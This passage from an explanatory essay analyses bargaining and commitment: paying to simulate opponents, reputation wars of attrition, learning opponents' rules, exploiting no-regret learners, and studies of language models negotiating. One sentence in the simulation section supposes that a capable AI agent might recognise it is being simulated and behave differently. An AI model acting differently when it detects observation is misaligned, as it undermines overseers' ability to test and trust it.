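Greater predictive power helps this last agent because it uses that power to find out why its opponent is demanding 9. But its policy also gives opponents a reason to disguise themselves as rocks. A disguise that works with probability s earns 9s on average, compared with 5 for an honest request, so the agent must see through more than four disguises in nine to make them unprofitable. An agent that can't tell opponents apart could instead use Yudkowsky's rule and yield to a demand for 9 slightly less than five times in nine. This does better than always yielding as long as r is below about 0.9.

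It is hard to tell whether the human's demand in Soares and Fallenstein's game depends on the agent's policy. He writes 9 because he expects the agent to yield, but he bases this on what he has heard about such agents, without examining this one. If he would have heard the same things whatever this agent's policy was, then the policy doesn't affect his demand, and refusing him gains the agent nothing unless it changes what later opponents hear.

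### Paying to simulate the other side

These agents foresee the other side's choice automatically. In practice, simulating a counterpart takes effort, and an agent can choose not to do it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to learn exactly what the other will do.

In the main example, Alice is deciding whether to let an AI system from a company called Bobble manage her 100,000 dollars in savings. If she trusts Bobble and its AI cooperates, each side gains 25,000 dollars. If the AI defects, Alice loses her 100,000 and Bobble gains 150,000. If she walks away, neither gains anything. Without simulation, Bobble defects with high probability in every equilibrium, so Alice walks away.

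Bobble then shares enough of the AI's code for Alice to simulate it at a cost of 7,000 dollars. In the resulting equilibrium, Bobble defects only 7% of the time, and Alice runs the simulation five times in six and otherwise trusts Bobble.

- Bobble gets 25,000 dollars by cooperating. If it defects, it gets 150,000 one time in six and nothing otherwise, which also averages 25,000.
- Alice averages 16,250 dollars if she trusts Bobble without checking, since she gains 25,000 with probability 0.93 and loses 100,000 with probability 0.07. If she simulates, she avoids the loss but pays 7,000, which also leaves her with 16,250.

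Both sides do better than in the equilibrium where Alice walks away, which still exists. When simulation gets cheaper, Bobble defects less often, by one percentage point for every 1,000 dollars taken off the cost. Surprisingly, Alice doesn't simulate more often, because at any cost between 0 and 20,000 dollars she has to simulate five times in six to keep Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

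If a subsidy more than covers Alice's cost of simulating Bobble, she will always simulate and respond to what she finds. Kovařík and colleagues prove that any game with subsidised simulation becomes a pure commitment game, in which the simulated player is the Stackelberg leader and commits to a single action. Alice and Bobble both benefit in this case, because Bobble's best commitment is to cooperate.

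By the same result, the simulated player in the demand game gets 9 dollars and the simulator gets 1, if the simulated player, as leader, cannot count on ties being broken in its favour. An equal split can still be an equilibrium when simulation is free, because two players who expect to split 5 and 5 have no reason to change their demands, but it is no longer one when the simulator is paid to simulate.

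Access to simulation can hurt a player even when simulating is free and voluntary. In this game from the same paper, the simulator chooses the row, and its payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player chooses Left, which is better for it in both rows, and the row player responds with Down and gets 2. If the row player simulates, the column player does better by choosing Right, because the row player will then respond with Up. This raises the column player's payoff from 1 to 2 and lowers the row player's from 2 to 1. The row player would like to promise not to simulate, but the column player cannot see whether it has kept the promise.

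Whether simulation hurts the simulator can also depend on how the two sides would have played without it. In the earlier 10-dollar race, an agent gets 2 dollars if its rival knows it will check. That is 1.20 dollars less than it averages if both randomise, and 6 dollars less than it would have got by leading.

Kovařík and colleagues also prove that simulation never hurts the simulator in a zero-sum game. The better predictor can therefore be at a disadvantage only in games that are not zero-sum, such as bargaining.

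Both players can also lose from simulation. Suppose two partners could earn 100 each from a business, and one of them would then protect the profits with a password. If the other partner can easily simulate the choice of password, he will steal the money. The first partner expects this and refuses to start the business.

### When the simulation is less revealing

Alice's simulation shows her what Bobble's AI will do, even if the AI chooses at random. If she could learn only the probabilities, Bobble could set the chance of defection at 20%, the highest at which trusting the AI doesn't lose her money on average. Bobble would average $50,000 and Alice would average nothing, so she would have no reason to pay for the simulation.

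*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) shows that this weaker kind of simulation can still help if the simulator can choose how much to trust the other side. In the equilibrium it constructs, the simulator sometimes simulates and otherwise extends only limited trust, and does better than it would by walking away.

The simulated player can be very simple. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* gives an example in which player 1 can keep 3 dollars or send them to player 2. If player 1 sends the money, it doubles to 6 dollars, and player 2 either keeps it all or returns 4. Player 2 only needs a program that always returns 4, and player 1 can simulate this program before sending the money. If player 2 could choose any amount to return, it could return just over 3 dollars and keep almost the whole gain.

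These results depend on the simulator always choosing a best response to what it learns, an assumption that Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge limits how widely their results apply. If the simulator had visibly bound itself to write 5 in the demand game, 9 would be a losing demand for the other side, no matter how well the simulator could predict that side's number.

The simulated copy must also match the real agent, but a capable agent might recognise that it is in a simulation and behave differently.

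### Are these problems a fair test?

No way of making decisions can succeed at every problem. Someone could design a game that punishes every agent except those that choose the first option in alphabetical order. Decision theorists therefore often restrict their comparisons to "fair" problems, in which the payoffs depend on what an agent chooses, or would choose, but not on how it reaches the choice. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard because the predictor responds only to the agent's choice.

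*Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem* doubts that Drescher's version of the problem is fair. The predictor in that version can reliably forecast only agents whose reasoning is simple enough for it to follow, so two agents that would make the same choice may face different forecasts. A commenter who had defined three formal classes of fair problems agrees that Drescher's version fits none of them.

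Other commenters defend the problem. One imagines a long series of similar cases in which the predictor learns from the earlier ones. The predictor would eventually learn to forecast any consistent policy, whatever code produced it, so only the policy would matter. Another thinks a problem is fair if it captures some aspect of a real one, and believes this one captures an aspect of bargaining.

The idea of a weak predictor can be stretched to cover a program that predicts nothing. A sceptic's joke describes one whose only command is "defect", with a comment in the code claiming that it defects only because it knows you will. The comment has no effect on what the program does, so the program is a true rock, which defects whatever the other agent's policy is. An agent can lose to it without having reasoned badly, but losing to a predictor that would have responded to a better policy is a real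 failure, even if that predictor is much weaker than the agent.

### Settling the policy early

One remedy is for the agent to choose its policy before it has worked out too much. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* describes how to do this with a logical inductor, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. The agent first runs the inductor briefly and uses the rough probabilities to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for much longer and uses the results as the policy specifies.

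In "agent simulates predictor", this works if the predictor has enough time to reproduce the agent's brief first stage but not its longer second stage. During the first stage, the agent doesn't yet know the forecast, but it can tell that the forecast will depend on its policy. It therefore chooses to take one box, and the predictor works this out and fills that box. If the predictor needs only a 95% chance of one-boxing to fill the box, the agent can set its probability just above that and gain about 50 dollars on average from occasionally taking both.

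In the demand game, the agent could decide to refuse a 9 before calculating what the human will write. To choose well, it needs at least a rough estimate of how many opponents are true rocks. Yielding gets the agent $1 whatever that share is, while refusing gets it an average of $4.50 if 10% are true rocks and $0.50 if 90% are. If those two shares are equally likely, refusing has the higher average payoff.

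The essay calls its own method a "dirty trick" because nothing in it determines how long the first stage should last. An agent that ends the stage too early may have beliefs too poor to choose a sensible policy, while one that ends it too late already knows the forecast and has become the follower. The method also fixes the policy, so an agent that later thinks of a better one may be unable to switch. When two agents both use the method, each has a reason to shorten its first stage, which brings back the commitment race.

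An owner can make the first-stage decision for the agent by fixing a minimum share in its code before it simulates anyone. The agent can then use its predictions for anything except lowering that minimum. The owner still has to estimate how many opponents would demand 9 dollars despite the minimum.

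## How does an agent bargain against a fixed rule it does not know?

An agent that does not know its opponent's rule must infer it from behaviour, and the opponent may only be pretending to follow one.

### Opponents that may only be pretending

In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) study two bargainers who each have some chance of being a commitment type. A commitment type never changes its demand, accepts any offer that meets it, and refuses all others. An ordinary bargainer can imitate a commitment type.

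If the two demands add up to more than the surplus, neither side wants to be the first to reveal that it is flexible. Abreu and Gul prove that when offers follow each other quickly, a side that reveals its flexibility accepts the other's demand almost at once. Bargaining therefore becomes a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in.

Let a_i be player i's demand as a share of the surplus, and r_i its discount rate, the rate at which a deal loses value to it through delay. If player j gives in now, it gets 1 − a_i, so waiting costs it r_j(1 − a_i) per unit of time. If player i gives in first, player j gains an extra a_i + a_j − 1. In equilibrium these balance, and player i concedes at the rate

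r_j(1 − a_i) / (a_i + a_j − 1).

Suppose A and B both demand 0.6 and both have a discount rate of 0.1 per month. Each concedes at a rate of 0.1 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 0.2 per month, so a side that is still holding out has about an 18% chance of conceding within the next month. Commitment types never concede, so each month without a concession makes both sides look more likely to be commitment types. If A starts with a 0.1 chance of being one and B with a 0.01 chance, A would look certain to be one after 11.5 months and B only after 23.

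In equilibrium, the probability that each agent is a commitment type must reach 1 at the same moment. If A's reached 1 first, a flexible B would give in at that point. A flexible A would foresee this and stop conceding shortly beforehand, which contradicts the constant rate of concession. The less credible agent, B, must therefore concede at the start with some probability. By the formula in Levin's *Bargaining and Reputation* (2006), this probability is 1 − 0.01/0.1, or 0.9. If B does not concede then, the probability that it is a commitment type rises from 0.01 to 0.1, equal to A's.

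When they bargain over 10 dollars, a flexible A averages 5.80 and a flexible B averages 4, which is what B would get by giving in at once. If both had started at 0.1, each would average 4, and delay would cost them a total of 2 dollars. A difference in credibility gives the more credible side more money and shortens the delay.

Asking for more makes a player weaker. If one player demands 0.7 and the other 0.6, the player demanding 0.7 leaves its rival less to lose by waiting, so it concedes more slowly and builds its reputation more slowly. If both players are equally patient and each has a 0.01 chance of being committed, the greedier player has to concede immediately 68% of the time.

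As the chance of commitment shrinks towards zero, so does the delay. Abreu and Gul find that if the players have many commitment types to imitate, player i's share approaches r_j/(r_i + r_j), where r_i and r_j are the players' discount rates. (Levin's notes print this formula with the wrong rate in the numerator.) A player who discounts at half its rival's rate gets two thirds. Rubinstein's game approaches the same split as offers become more frequent, so a very small chance that the other side is committed leads to the same division as patience alone.

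In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) ran the game in a laboratory with stubborn types built into it. The human subjects imitated those types, roughly as the theory predicts.

A reputation can also be at stake in several negotiations at once. In *Reputational Spillovers* (2026), a central player bargains separately with several others. If it concedes to one of them, the rest learn that it is not a commitment type, and it has no reputation left to defend in the remaining negotiations. An owner who runs many copies of one agent faces the same problem if counterparts can share what they learn, because a concession by one copy then weakens all of them.

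### One patient player against many newcomers

The war of attrition arises because both sides can build a reputation. A patient player does much better if its opponents each play only once but can see everything that happened before. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, assume some positive chance, however small, that the patient player always takes the single action it would most like to commit to. They prove that its payoff in any Nash equilibrium then has a lower bound, which approaches its Stackelberg payoff as the player becomes more patient. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Reputation Effects* (2024) gives the intuition that the opponents eventually come to expect the action and respond to it.

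In the 10-dollar game, suppose a responder meets a new proposer each round, and every type of responder refuses 0 and accepts 9. The proposers start out thinking there is a 1% chance that this responder is a commitment type that always refuses less than 9. A proposer can be sure of keeping 1 dollar by offering 9. A lower offer leaves it at most 9 dollars, so it makes one only if it thinks the chance of refusal is at most 8/9. If the responder then refuses, the proposers' estimate that it is a commitment type rises by a factor of at least 9/8. The estimate starts at 1% and can't exceed 100%, so low offers stop after at most 39 refusals.

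A responder with a discount factor of 0.999 per round is therefore guaranteed the equivalent of 8.66 dollars a round, even if all 39 refusals come at the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, the guarantee is only 15 cents a round.

The theorem applies to games with simultaneous moves. Levine and Fudenberg warn that it needs modifying for other games, because opponents may never see the behaviour that matters. In the earlier game of Peter and Mary, if nobody trusts Mary, she never gets to show whether she would cooperate or cheat, so she can't earn a reputation. The responder above doesn't have this problem, because every low offer gives it a chance to refuse publicly.

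### Learning a rule by trying commitments

Suppose the opponent follows a fixed rule and accepts any offer above some unknown minimum between 1 and 9 dollars. A proposer can find the minimum in at most four rounds by offering 5 dollars first and then repeatedly halving the remaining range. The same method works for a leader choosing a mixed strategy. In the earlier two-by-two game, the follower plays Right as long as the leader plays Top no more than half the time. A leader that doesn't know this threshold can find it to within a thousandth in ten trials by varying the probability of Top and watching how the follower responds.

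The follower's payoffs affect the leader only through the follower's best responses (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025, *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*), so the leader never has to learn the payoffs themselves. The leader's possible mixed strategies divide into regions, one for each response. Once the leader knows the boundaries, it can compute its best commitment with the linear programs described earlier.

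Learning gets much harder if the opponent changes from round to round. In *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026) consider a leader that meets a randomly drawn type of follower each round and knows neither the types' payoffs nor how common each type is. They measure the leader's regret, which is the total payoff it loses compared with using the best commitment from the start.

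If the leader sees only the follower's action, the regret can be very large. Bollini and colleagues construct games in which the leader earns something only inside one tiny region of commitments. Every commitment outside it produces the same feedback, so the leader has to search for the region without guidance. If the payoffs take 32 bits to write down, the regret can be on the order of 2^64, even with only a few actions and types.

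If the leader also learns each follower's type after the round, it can use Bollini and colleagues' method, which estimates how common the types are, ignores the rare ones, maps how the others respond and discards commitments that are clearly too poor. The method then repeats these steps at twice the precision. Its regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so playing a hundred times as long cuts the average loss per round to about a tenth. A bargaining agent may therefore benefit considerably from finding out afterwards whom it was dealing with.

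An agent can sometimes predict its opponent's type before it commits to a move. A wildlife park may use camera footage to predict what kind of intruder is coming, and a selling agent may learn something about a buyer from the platform the buyer uses. In *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games*, Balcan, Fragkia and Harris (2026) study leaders that have a set of candidate rules linking such clues to types, one of which is correct. They define a measure, the Stackelberg-Littlestone dimension, that determines the lowest regret any leader can guarantee. Standard measures of how hard it is to predict the type can greatly overstate the difficulty, because some wrong predictions do not lower the leader's payoff. For example, a seller does not need to distinguish between two kinds of buyer if the same offer is its best choice for both.

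Balcan and colleagues note that their results need only each type's response function. The results therefore also cover a program with no payoffs, provided the leader already knows how each kind of program responds. Halving the range works with a payoff-maximising follower because it switches response at a single boundary. It is less safe with an arbitrary program, which might accept 4 dollars, refuse 5 and accept 6. An agent that skipped some of these offers would miss the pattern.

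### Opponents that learn from experience

Many automated bidders and pricing programs follow a rule for learning instead of a rule for acting. A common kind is the no-regret algorithm, whose average payoff eventually comes close to that of the best single action in hindsight. A leader can use this guarantee to steer the learner.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that under mild assumptions a leader that knows the game can earn almost its Stackelberg payoff on average against any no-regret learner. The leader keeps playing its best commitment, adjusted slightly so that the response it wants is strictly best for the learner. Any other response adds to the learner's regret, so the learner can't deviate often.

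Suppose a learner's total regret in the two-by-two game is at most 1,000 over a million rounds. If the leader plays Top 47% of the time, Left earns the learner 0.06 less per round than Right, so the learner can play Left in at most 1.7% of rounds. The leader then averages at least 3.44, compared with 2 in the Nash equilibrium, and the learner averages about 0.53 instead of 1. Playing Top 49% of the time would earn the leader more if the learner always played Right, but it lowers the leader's guaranteed average to 3.39, because Left then earns the learner only 0.02 less than Right and the learner can play it three times as often.

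This learner is at least safe from anything worse, because Deng and colleagues show that a no-regret learner with only two actions never lets the leader average much more than its Stackelberg payoff. A learner with three or more actions may let the leader do so. Several popular algorithms mostly play whatever has done best so far, which lets a leader build a misleading history and then profit from it. A leader can still exploit a learner that has low regret over every stretch of rounds, not just over the whole game. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) describes a learner with this guarantee that shifts its mixture step by step towards actions that are earning high payoffs. In one three-by-three game, a leader that switches actions whenever this learner has settled on a single action earns about 1/2 per round, although the leader's Stackelberg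 payoff is only 1/3.

A learner does even worse if its moves are predictable. In a version of matching pennies where the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, a leader that can simulate a deterministic learner wins every round and gets twice its Stackelberg payoff.

A learner can protect itself with a stronger guarantee called no swap regret, which means it could not have gained much by switching from one action to another every time it played that action. Deng and colleagues prove that a leader facing such a learner can earn no more than about its Stackelberg payoff. A learner with a budget can't guarantee low regret against every opponent, but Fikioris and colleagues construct a randomised learner that a leader cannot exploit beyond the budgeted version of the Stackelberg payoff. This learner repeatedly forecasts what the leader will do, corrects systematic errors in its forecasts, and chooses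 its actions in response to them.

In all of these cases the protected learner still gets only a follower's payoff. To do better, it would have to stop responding to whatever the leader does, or hide its payoffs. Zhang and colleagues prove that hiding them can work. They give two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs and show that, whatever method the leader uses, some no-regret learner keeps the leader well below its Stackelberg payoff in one of them. If the leader knows more about how the learner updates, it can succeed by using a small share of the rounds to work out the learner's payoffs before committing.

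A leader that knows the learner's algorithm exactly may still not be able to exploit it fully. Each of the leader's actions changes the learner's experience and therefore all its later responses. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) finds that planning the best sequence of actions against a given learner can be computationally hard.

### Does the better-informed side win?

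Most of this research assumes that one side plans for the long term and the other responds mechanically. In *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024), both sides plan ahead. Each chooses an algorithm for playing an entire long repeated game, and the two choices must be such that neither side can gain by switching to another algorithm.

If one player knows the game exactly, there is always an equilibrium in which it gets its Stackelberg payoff. A player with slightly less information may be unable to get its own Stackelberg payoff in any equilibrium, however long they play. In the example used to show this, the uninformed player would commit to a different strategy in each of two possible games, but the informed player prefers the strategy it would face in the first, so it behaves as if the first game were the real one. Similarly, a buyer that can afford 50 dollars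 has a reason to bargain as if it could afford only 42.

The advantage can reverse when both sides are uncertain. In another example, the first player's payoffs are the same in both possible games, while the second player's are between 1 and 2 in one game and between 3 and 7 in the other. The second player can therefore identify the game after one round, even if it started with worse information.

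An uninformed agent has an easier task against a fixed rule than against a strategic opponent, because a fixed rule doesn't change its responses to mislead the agent. If the agent treats a strategic opponent as a fixed rule, it risks drawing the conclusions the opponent wants it to draw.

### A frozen language model as a reaction function

A language model with fixed weights, a fixed prompt and fixed sampling settings assigns a fixed probability to each possible reply at any point in a conversation. It is therefore a stochastic reaction function, which a counterpart can estimate by sampling its replies.

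*LLM-Stackelberg Games* (Zhu, 2025) builds a theory on this starting point. The leader picks a prompt, and its model turns the prompt into a message. The follower reads the message and picks its own prompt, which its model turns into an action. Both models are fixed distributions, so the players choose only their prompts. A leader that can't inspect the follower's model relies on a conjecture, a simplified model of how the follower replies. Zhu calls the outcome a conjectural equilibrium when the leader's prompt is best given the conjecture and the conjecture fits the follower's actual behaviour as closely as its form allows. Zhu illustrates the theory with an attacker who writes deceptive emails to a chosen target.

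Zhu still assumes that both players have utility functions, since the follower picks the prompt that serves it best. If the follower's owner has also fixed the prompt, the follower's side maximises nothing during the conversation, and the leader only has to find the message that draws the best replies.

Sampling can also take more trials than the result is worth. Suppose a model accepts 3 dollars out of 10 with probability 0.80 and 4 dollars with probability 0.95. The proposer earns 5.70 on average by offering 4 and 5.60 by offering 3. An agent would need about 3,800 trials of each offer to tell reliably which is better, and would gain only 10 cents per deal. A few dozen trials are enough to avoid serious mistakes, and more testing is justified only if the agent will make a great many deals.

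### Playing to the pool instead of the equilibrium

The GLEE competition, held in August 2026, tested this approach at scale. Agents played bargaining, price negotiation and persuasion games against a shared pool of people, language-model agents and simple programs. In bargaining, two players made alternating offers to divide a sum that lost value each round. The organisers scored each result by its percentile among payoffs others earned in the same role and setting, adjusted for the opponent's strength. A rating of 2000 was average, and 80 rating points corresponded to one percentile point.

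*Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (Srivastava and Aqlan, 2026) describes a competition agent that used fixed rules and no language model. In bargaining, it first asked for about what the top tenth of players had earned in that setting, then lowered its target each round. It used equilibrium calculations to limit its demands and to help decide which offers to accept. It reached an overall rating of 2056 over 117,280 games in the three families. The account placed 26th of 71, based on a copy running the same policy.

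Srivastava and Aqlan replayed 4,000 bargaining games with each of three snapshots of the pool to measure how much the tuning helped. The table shows how many rating points other versions lost. The last column covers only replays in which the records determine every move the opponent makes.

| Version | All replays | Opponent's moves all on record |
|---|---|---|
| Without the pool targets and limits | 274–330 | 251–429 |
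| Equilibrium play only | 1,994–2,007 | 418–678 |
| Even splits only | 1,074–1,136 | 443–603 |

The last column is more reliable because the larger losses depend partly on a model of how opponents would have responded to offers they never received. Even in that column, equilibrium play lost 5 to 8 percentile points. But the replayed opponents could not adapt, and when the researchers tested a different change in both replays and live games, the effect was about twice as large in the replays.

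Of the 19,454 opponents in the records that both accepted and refused offers in a game, 93.1% made choices consistent with a single minimum acceptable share. These minimums rose with the opponent's patience, but far less than Rubinstein's formula for a game without a deadline predicts. In one setting where the agent's discount factor was 0.95, the typical minimum was 28% of the money for opponents with a discount factor of 0.8 and about 51% for those that lost nothing by waiting. The formula gives 17% and 100%.

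In games with hidden information and no announced deadline, opponents accepted 83% of opening offers of exactly half the money, but only 61% of offers of 48%. However, a version of the agent that always opened with an even split and accepted low offers early scored 188 points less per game than the standard version, even though it closed more deals in the first round.

Another entry inferred too much from a single demand. The agent in *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (Arnold, 2026) used Rubinstein's formula with a running estimate of the opponent's discount factor. One demand from an erratic opponent raised the estimate from 0.82 to 0.92, and the agent responded with a large concession. Arnold then limited how far early observations could move the estimate. Against artificial opponents, replacing the estimates with fixed assumptions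 made almost no difference in bargaining. The agent finished 55th of 198 teams.

The pool of opponents also changed over time. *How Far Can an Agent Push?* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026) found that the same named opponents accepted 45% of its agent's near-equal offers at one point and 33% 18 hours later. The agent predicted acceptance best when it halved an observation's weight after four hours. Its bargaining rating rose to 2,431 on the second-to-last day, then fell by nearly 400 within a day, although its play stayed the same. One attempt to improve the agent failed because the new version had learned from data collected while opponents were becoming tougher. It undervalued refusing offers, so it asked for too little and accepted too much.

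### Does a prompted model have a utility function?

An owner can write "maximise your profit" in an agent's prompt, but a leader can use that instruction to predict how the agent will respond to commitments it has not tried only if the agent follows the instruction.

A leader can test whether a follower is maximising an expected payoff. The range of leader mixtures to which any one action is a best response has no gaps. If a model plays Right when the leader plays Top 20% and 40% of the time but reliably switches to Left at 30%, it is either indifferent between the two actions throughout that range or not maximising any expected payoff. A maximiser also has no reason to randomise unless it is indifferent, whereas a language model may accept an offer in one run and refuse the same offer in the next. Small, random departures from a best response can be treated as error, but replies that change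 with the wording of an offer when its terms stay the same are harder to explain this way.

The GLEE records support a limited version of the idea. We would expect a stable minimum from a party that values money and has some alternative to a deal, and the jump at an even split fits a party that also cares about fairness. But a simple program that refuses any offer below half would produce the same pattern. The pool also mixed people, programs and language models, and many games had too few offers to test consistency rigorously.

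A leader can treat a frozen model as a reaction function, even if no utility function fits the model's responses. It can do so only until the model's owner notices the losses and rewrites the prompt.

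## How do language models fare when they bargain in turns?

Language models often do well in negotiations by opening high. A high opening offer is an anchor rather than a commitment, because it pulls the final price towards it but leaves the party that made it free to move. If the seller of the used bicycle asks for 49 dollars and settles for 46, the opening demand may have helped by making the buyer overestimate the lowest price the seller would take. If the seller had committed to 49 dollars, it would have either sold the bicycle at that price or made no sale.

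A buyer that knows the seller's limit and chooses a best response has reason to give in to a commitment but not to react to an anchor, since the seller can still lower its price after anchoring. In most experiments with language models, the parties don't know each other's limits, so anchors can affect them.

A "binding" offer to sell at 46 dollars isn't a commitment in this sense either. It stops the seller from asking for more once the buyer accepts, but it doesn't stop the seller from taking less, which a commitment would do.

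### Opening high and coming down

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations between five models over items from Craigslist and Amazon. Each buyer had a secret maximum price and each seller a secret minimum. The seller posted a price, the buyer replied, and they took turns for up to 10 rounds. Agents made offers with software commands and sent messages separately, so it was always clear which prices were real offers.

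Every model played both roles against every model, including itself, over the same 600 listings. The table covers only the 400 listings where a deal could benefit both sides. The shares refer to the surplus in completed deals.

| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller | Deals closed as buyer | Deals closed as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | 98% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | 97% | 92% |
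| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% | 94% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% | 94% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | 86% | 95% |

As both buyer and seller, OpenAI's o3 took the largest share and closed the most deals, although its lead in deals as a seller was under half a percentage point. As a seller, it opened at 3.04 times its lowest acceptable price on average, compared with 1.97 to 2.14 for the other models. It then conceded faster than any other seller, giving up 55% of its remaining margin each round. As a buyer, o3 conceded more slowly than any other model. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, and got the smallest share and the fewest deals.

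o3 benefited from its high opening prices because it could lower them later. If it had been unable to, it would have sold very little. For the Craigslist listings, the lowest price a seller would take averaged 37.5% of the advertised price, and no buyer could pay more than 105% of the advertised price. At o3's average multiple of the seller's lowest price, a typical opening was 114% of the advertised price.

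The finding that hard bargaining doesn't reduce the number of deals rests mostly on this one model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, took the second-largest share as a seller, conceded slowly, and closed the fewest deals in that role. The models also differ in many ways besides their openings. Every agent's prompt included advice to open aggressively and make smaller and smaller concessions, so the ranking partly reflects how well each model followed it.

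A cleaner test changes only the opening price. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test in AgoraBench, a set of simulated markets. In one market, the seller of a camera opened at 550 dollars in one version and 520 dollars in another, and in a third version the buyer made the first proposal. The table gives the average price paid by three older Gemini models.

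| Buyer | Seller opens at 550 | Seller opens at 520 | Buyer proposes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 444.6 | 432.1 | 422.6 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 470.2 | 455.4 | 434.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 481.4 | 476.0 | 485.6 |

Lowering the opening price by 30 dollars lowered the final price by about 12, 15 and 5 dollars. The seller in AgoraBench always opens above what the buyer is willing to pay, so, as with o3, committing to that price would have prevented every sale.

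### Rigid offers

A model can also make extreme offers whatever its bargaining position. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models each negotiate the price of a house with a copy of itself 100 times. The seller would take no less than 225,000 dollars and the buyer would pay no more than 235,000. People given the same task usually settled at about 230,000. The model buyers' offers centred on 225,000, the seller's minimum, and the median price for each model was between 225,000 and 228,500.

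Shah and colleagues then varied each side's time pressure and its alternatives to a deal, in six combinations. When the prompts described the house in detail, GPT-4o-mini's median price was 225,000 in all six combinations and GPT-4.1-nano's was 235,000 in five of them, even though a stronger position should bring a better price.

These buyers didn't need to refuse anything to get their price, so their rigidity may not be commitment, even though the price barely responds to anything. The sellers often revealed their lowest acceptable price early in the conversation, against instructions. Shah and colleagues also conclude that better models don't negotiate better, which is too much to infer from four small models. In later experiments, stronger models often got better terms.

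### What did training against a fixed opponent do?

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two open-weight models, Qwen3 with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. The models first learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's negotiations with itself. They then learned by trial and error against GPT-4.1, which stayed the same throughout, earning rewards for valid commands, consistent offers and a larger share of the surplus.

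Training by imitation raised the models' share of the surplus by 15 to 40 percentage points, but usually led to fewer deals. When the 14-billion-parameter model sold to GPT-4.1, its deal rate fell from 97.3% to 49.3%. Training by trial and error then raised the rate to 99.0%, but the model's share ended at 40.2%, close to its original 39.4%.

Multiplying a model's share of the surplus in completed deals by its deal rate gives the share of all available surplus it captured. For the 14-billion-parameter model as a seller, this was 38% before training, at most 34% after imitation and 40% after trial and error. For the 8-billion-parameter model as a buyer, it rose from 12% to 28% after imitation. Trial and error then cut that model's share of the surplus in completed deals to 20.4%, so it would have captured less than the 28% it reached after imitation even if it had closed every deal.

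Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which gave nothing for a larger share unless the model reached a deal. This cannot fully explain the 8-billion buyer's result. Where a deal could benefit both sides, the average of that part of the reward is the share multiplied by the deal rate, and trial and error lowered this average for the buyer when it was supposed to raise it. The reward better explains why the 8-billion seller accepted losses more often after trial and error. A model earned nothing for its share whether it walked away or accepted a loss, so it had little reason to avoid losses. When no deal could benefit both sides, the seller agreed to a price below its limit in 0.25% of negotiations with o3-mini after imitation and in 6.5% after trial and error.

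Training of this kind gives a model little chance to learn the value of commitment. GPT-4.1 had no access to the trainee's policy or its earlier refusals, so refusing low offers in one negotiation could not lead to a better opening offer in the next.

### Proposing first and being able to wait

In Bergemann's study, the seller always posted the first price, so its larger share could come from moving first or from being the seller. The seller got only 51.5% of the surplus when DeepSeek-V3 bargained with itself, but 67.7% when o3 did. Posting the first price therefore gave the seller little advantage unless the model used it to open high.

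Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, varied who proposed first. A seller and a buyer bargained over a quantity of goods and a total payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. Both agents knew both discount factors and had up to ten rounds. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba took part in 9,840 negotiations. In the 2,160 negotiations of the core experiment, each model bargained with itself under every combination of two levels of demand, two orders of proposing and four pairs of discount factors.

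Proposing first made almost no difference. Buyers got 54.1% of the surplus when they proposed first and 52.8% when they proposed second. Under Rubinstein's formula, the party that proposes first gets about 8 percentage points more, averaged over the same four pairs of discount factors. His game has no private information or deadline, so the comparison is only rough.

The discount factors mattered much more. When the buyer's discount factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, the equilibrium that Liang and Xu used as a benchmark gave the buyer about 91% of the surplus, and the models gave the buyer 70.9%. When the two factors were swapped, the benchmark gave the buyer 13% and the models gave the buyer 40.2%. The models therefore gave the buyer more when it was the more patient side, but the difference was only about 39% as large as in the benchmark. The GLEE records showed a similar gap.

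Patience, demand, order and the models' general level of capability together explained only 15% of the variation in the split, and Liang and Xu attribute 90% of that share to patience. The split also depended heavily on which company had made the model. When models bargained with themselves, buyers averaged 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. With Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, buyers got 91%.

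These figures don't directly predict the results of negotiations between different models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro split the surplus almost equally with itself, but got 66.7% as a buyer against the leading OpenAI and Alibaba models. It often opened by claiming 82 to 92% of the surplus, while its opponents did not. Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3% as a seller against other companies' models.

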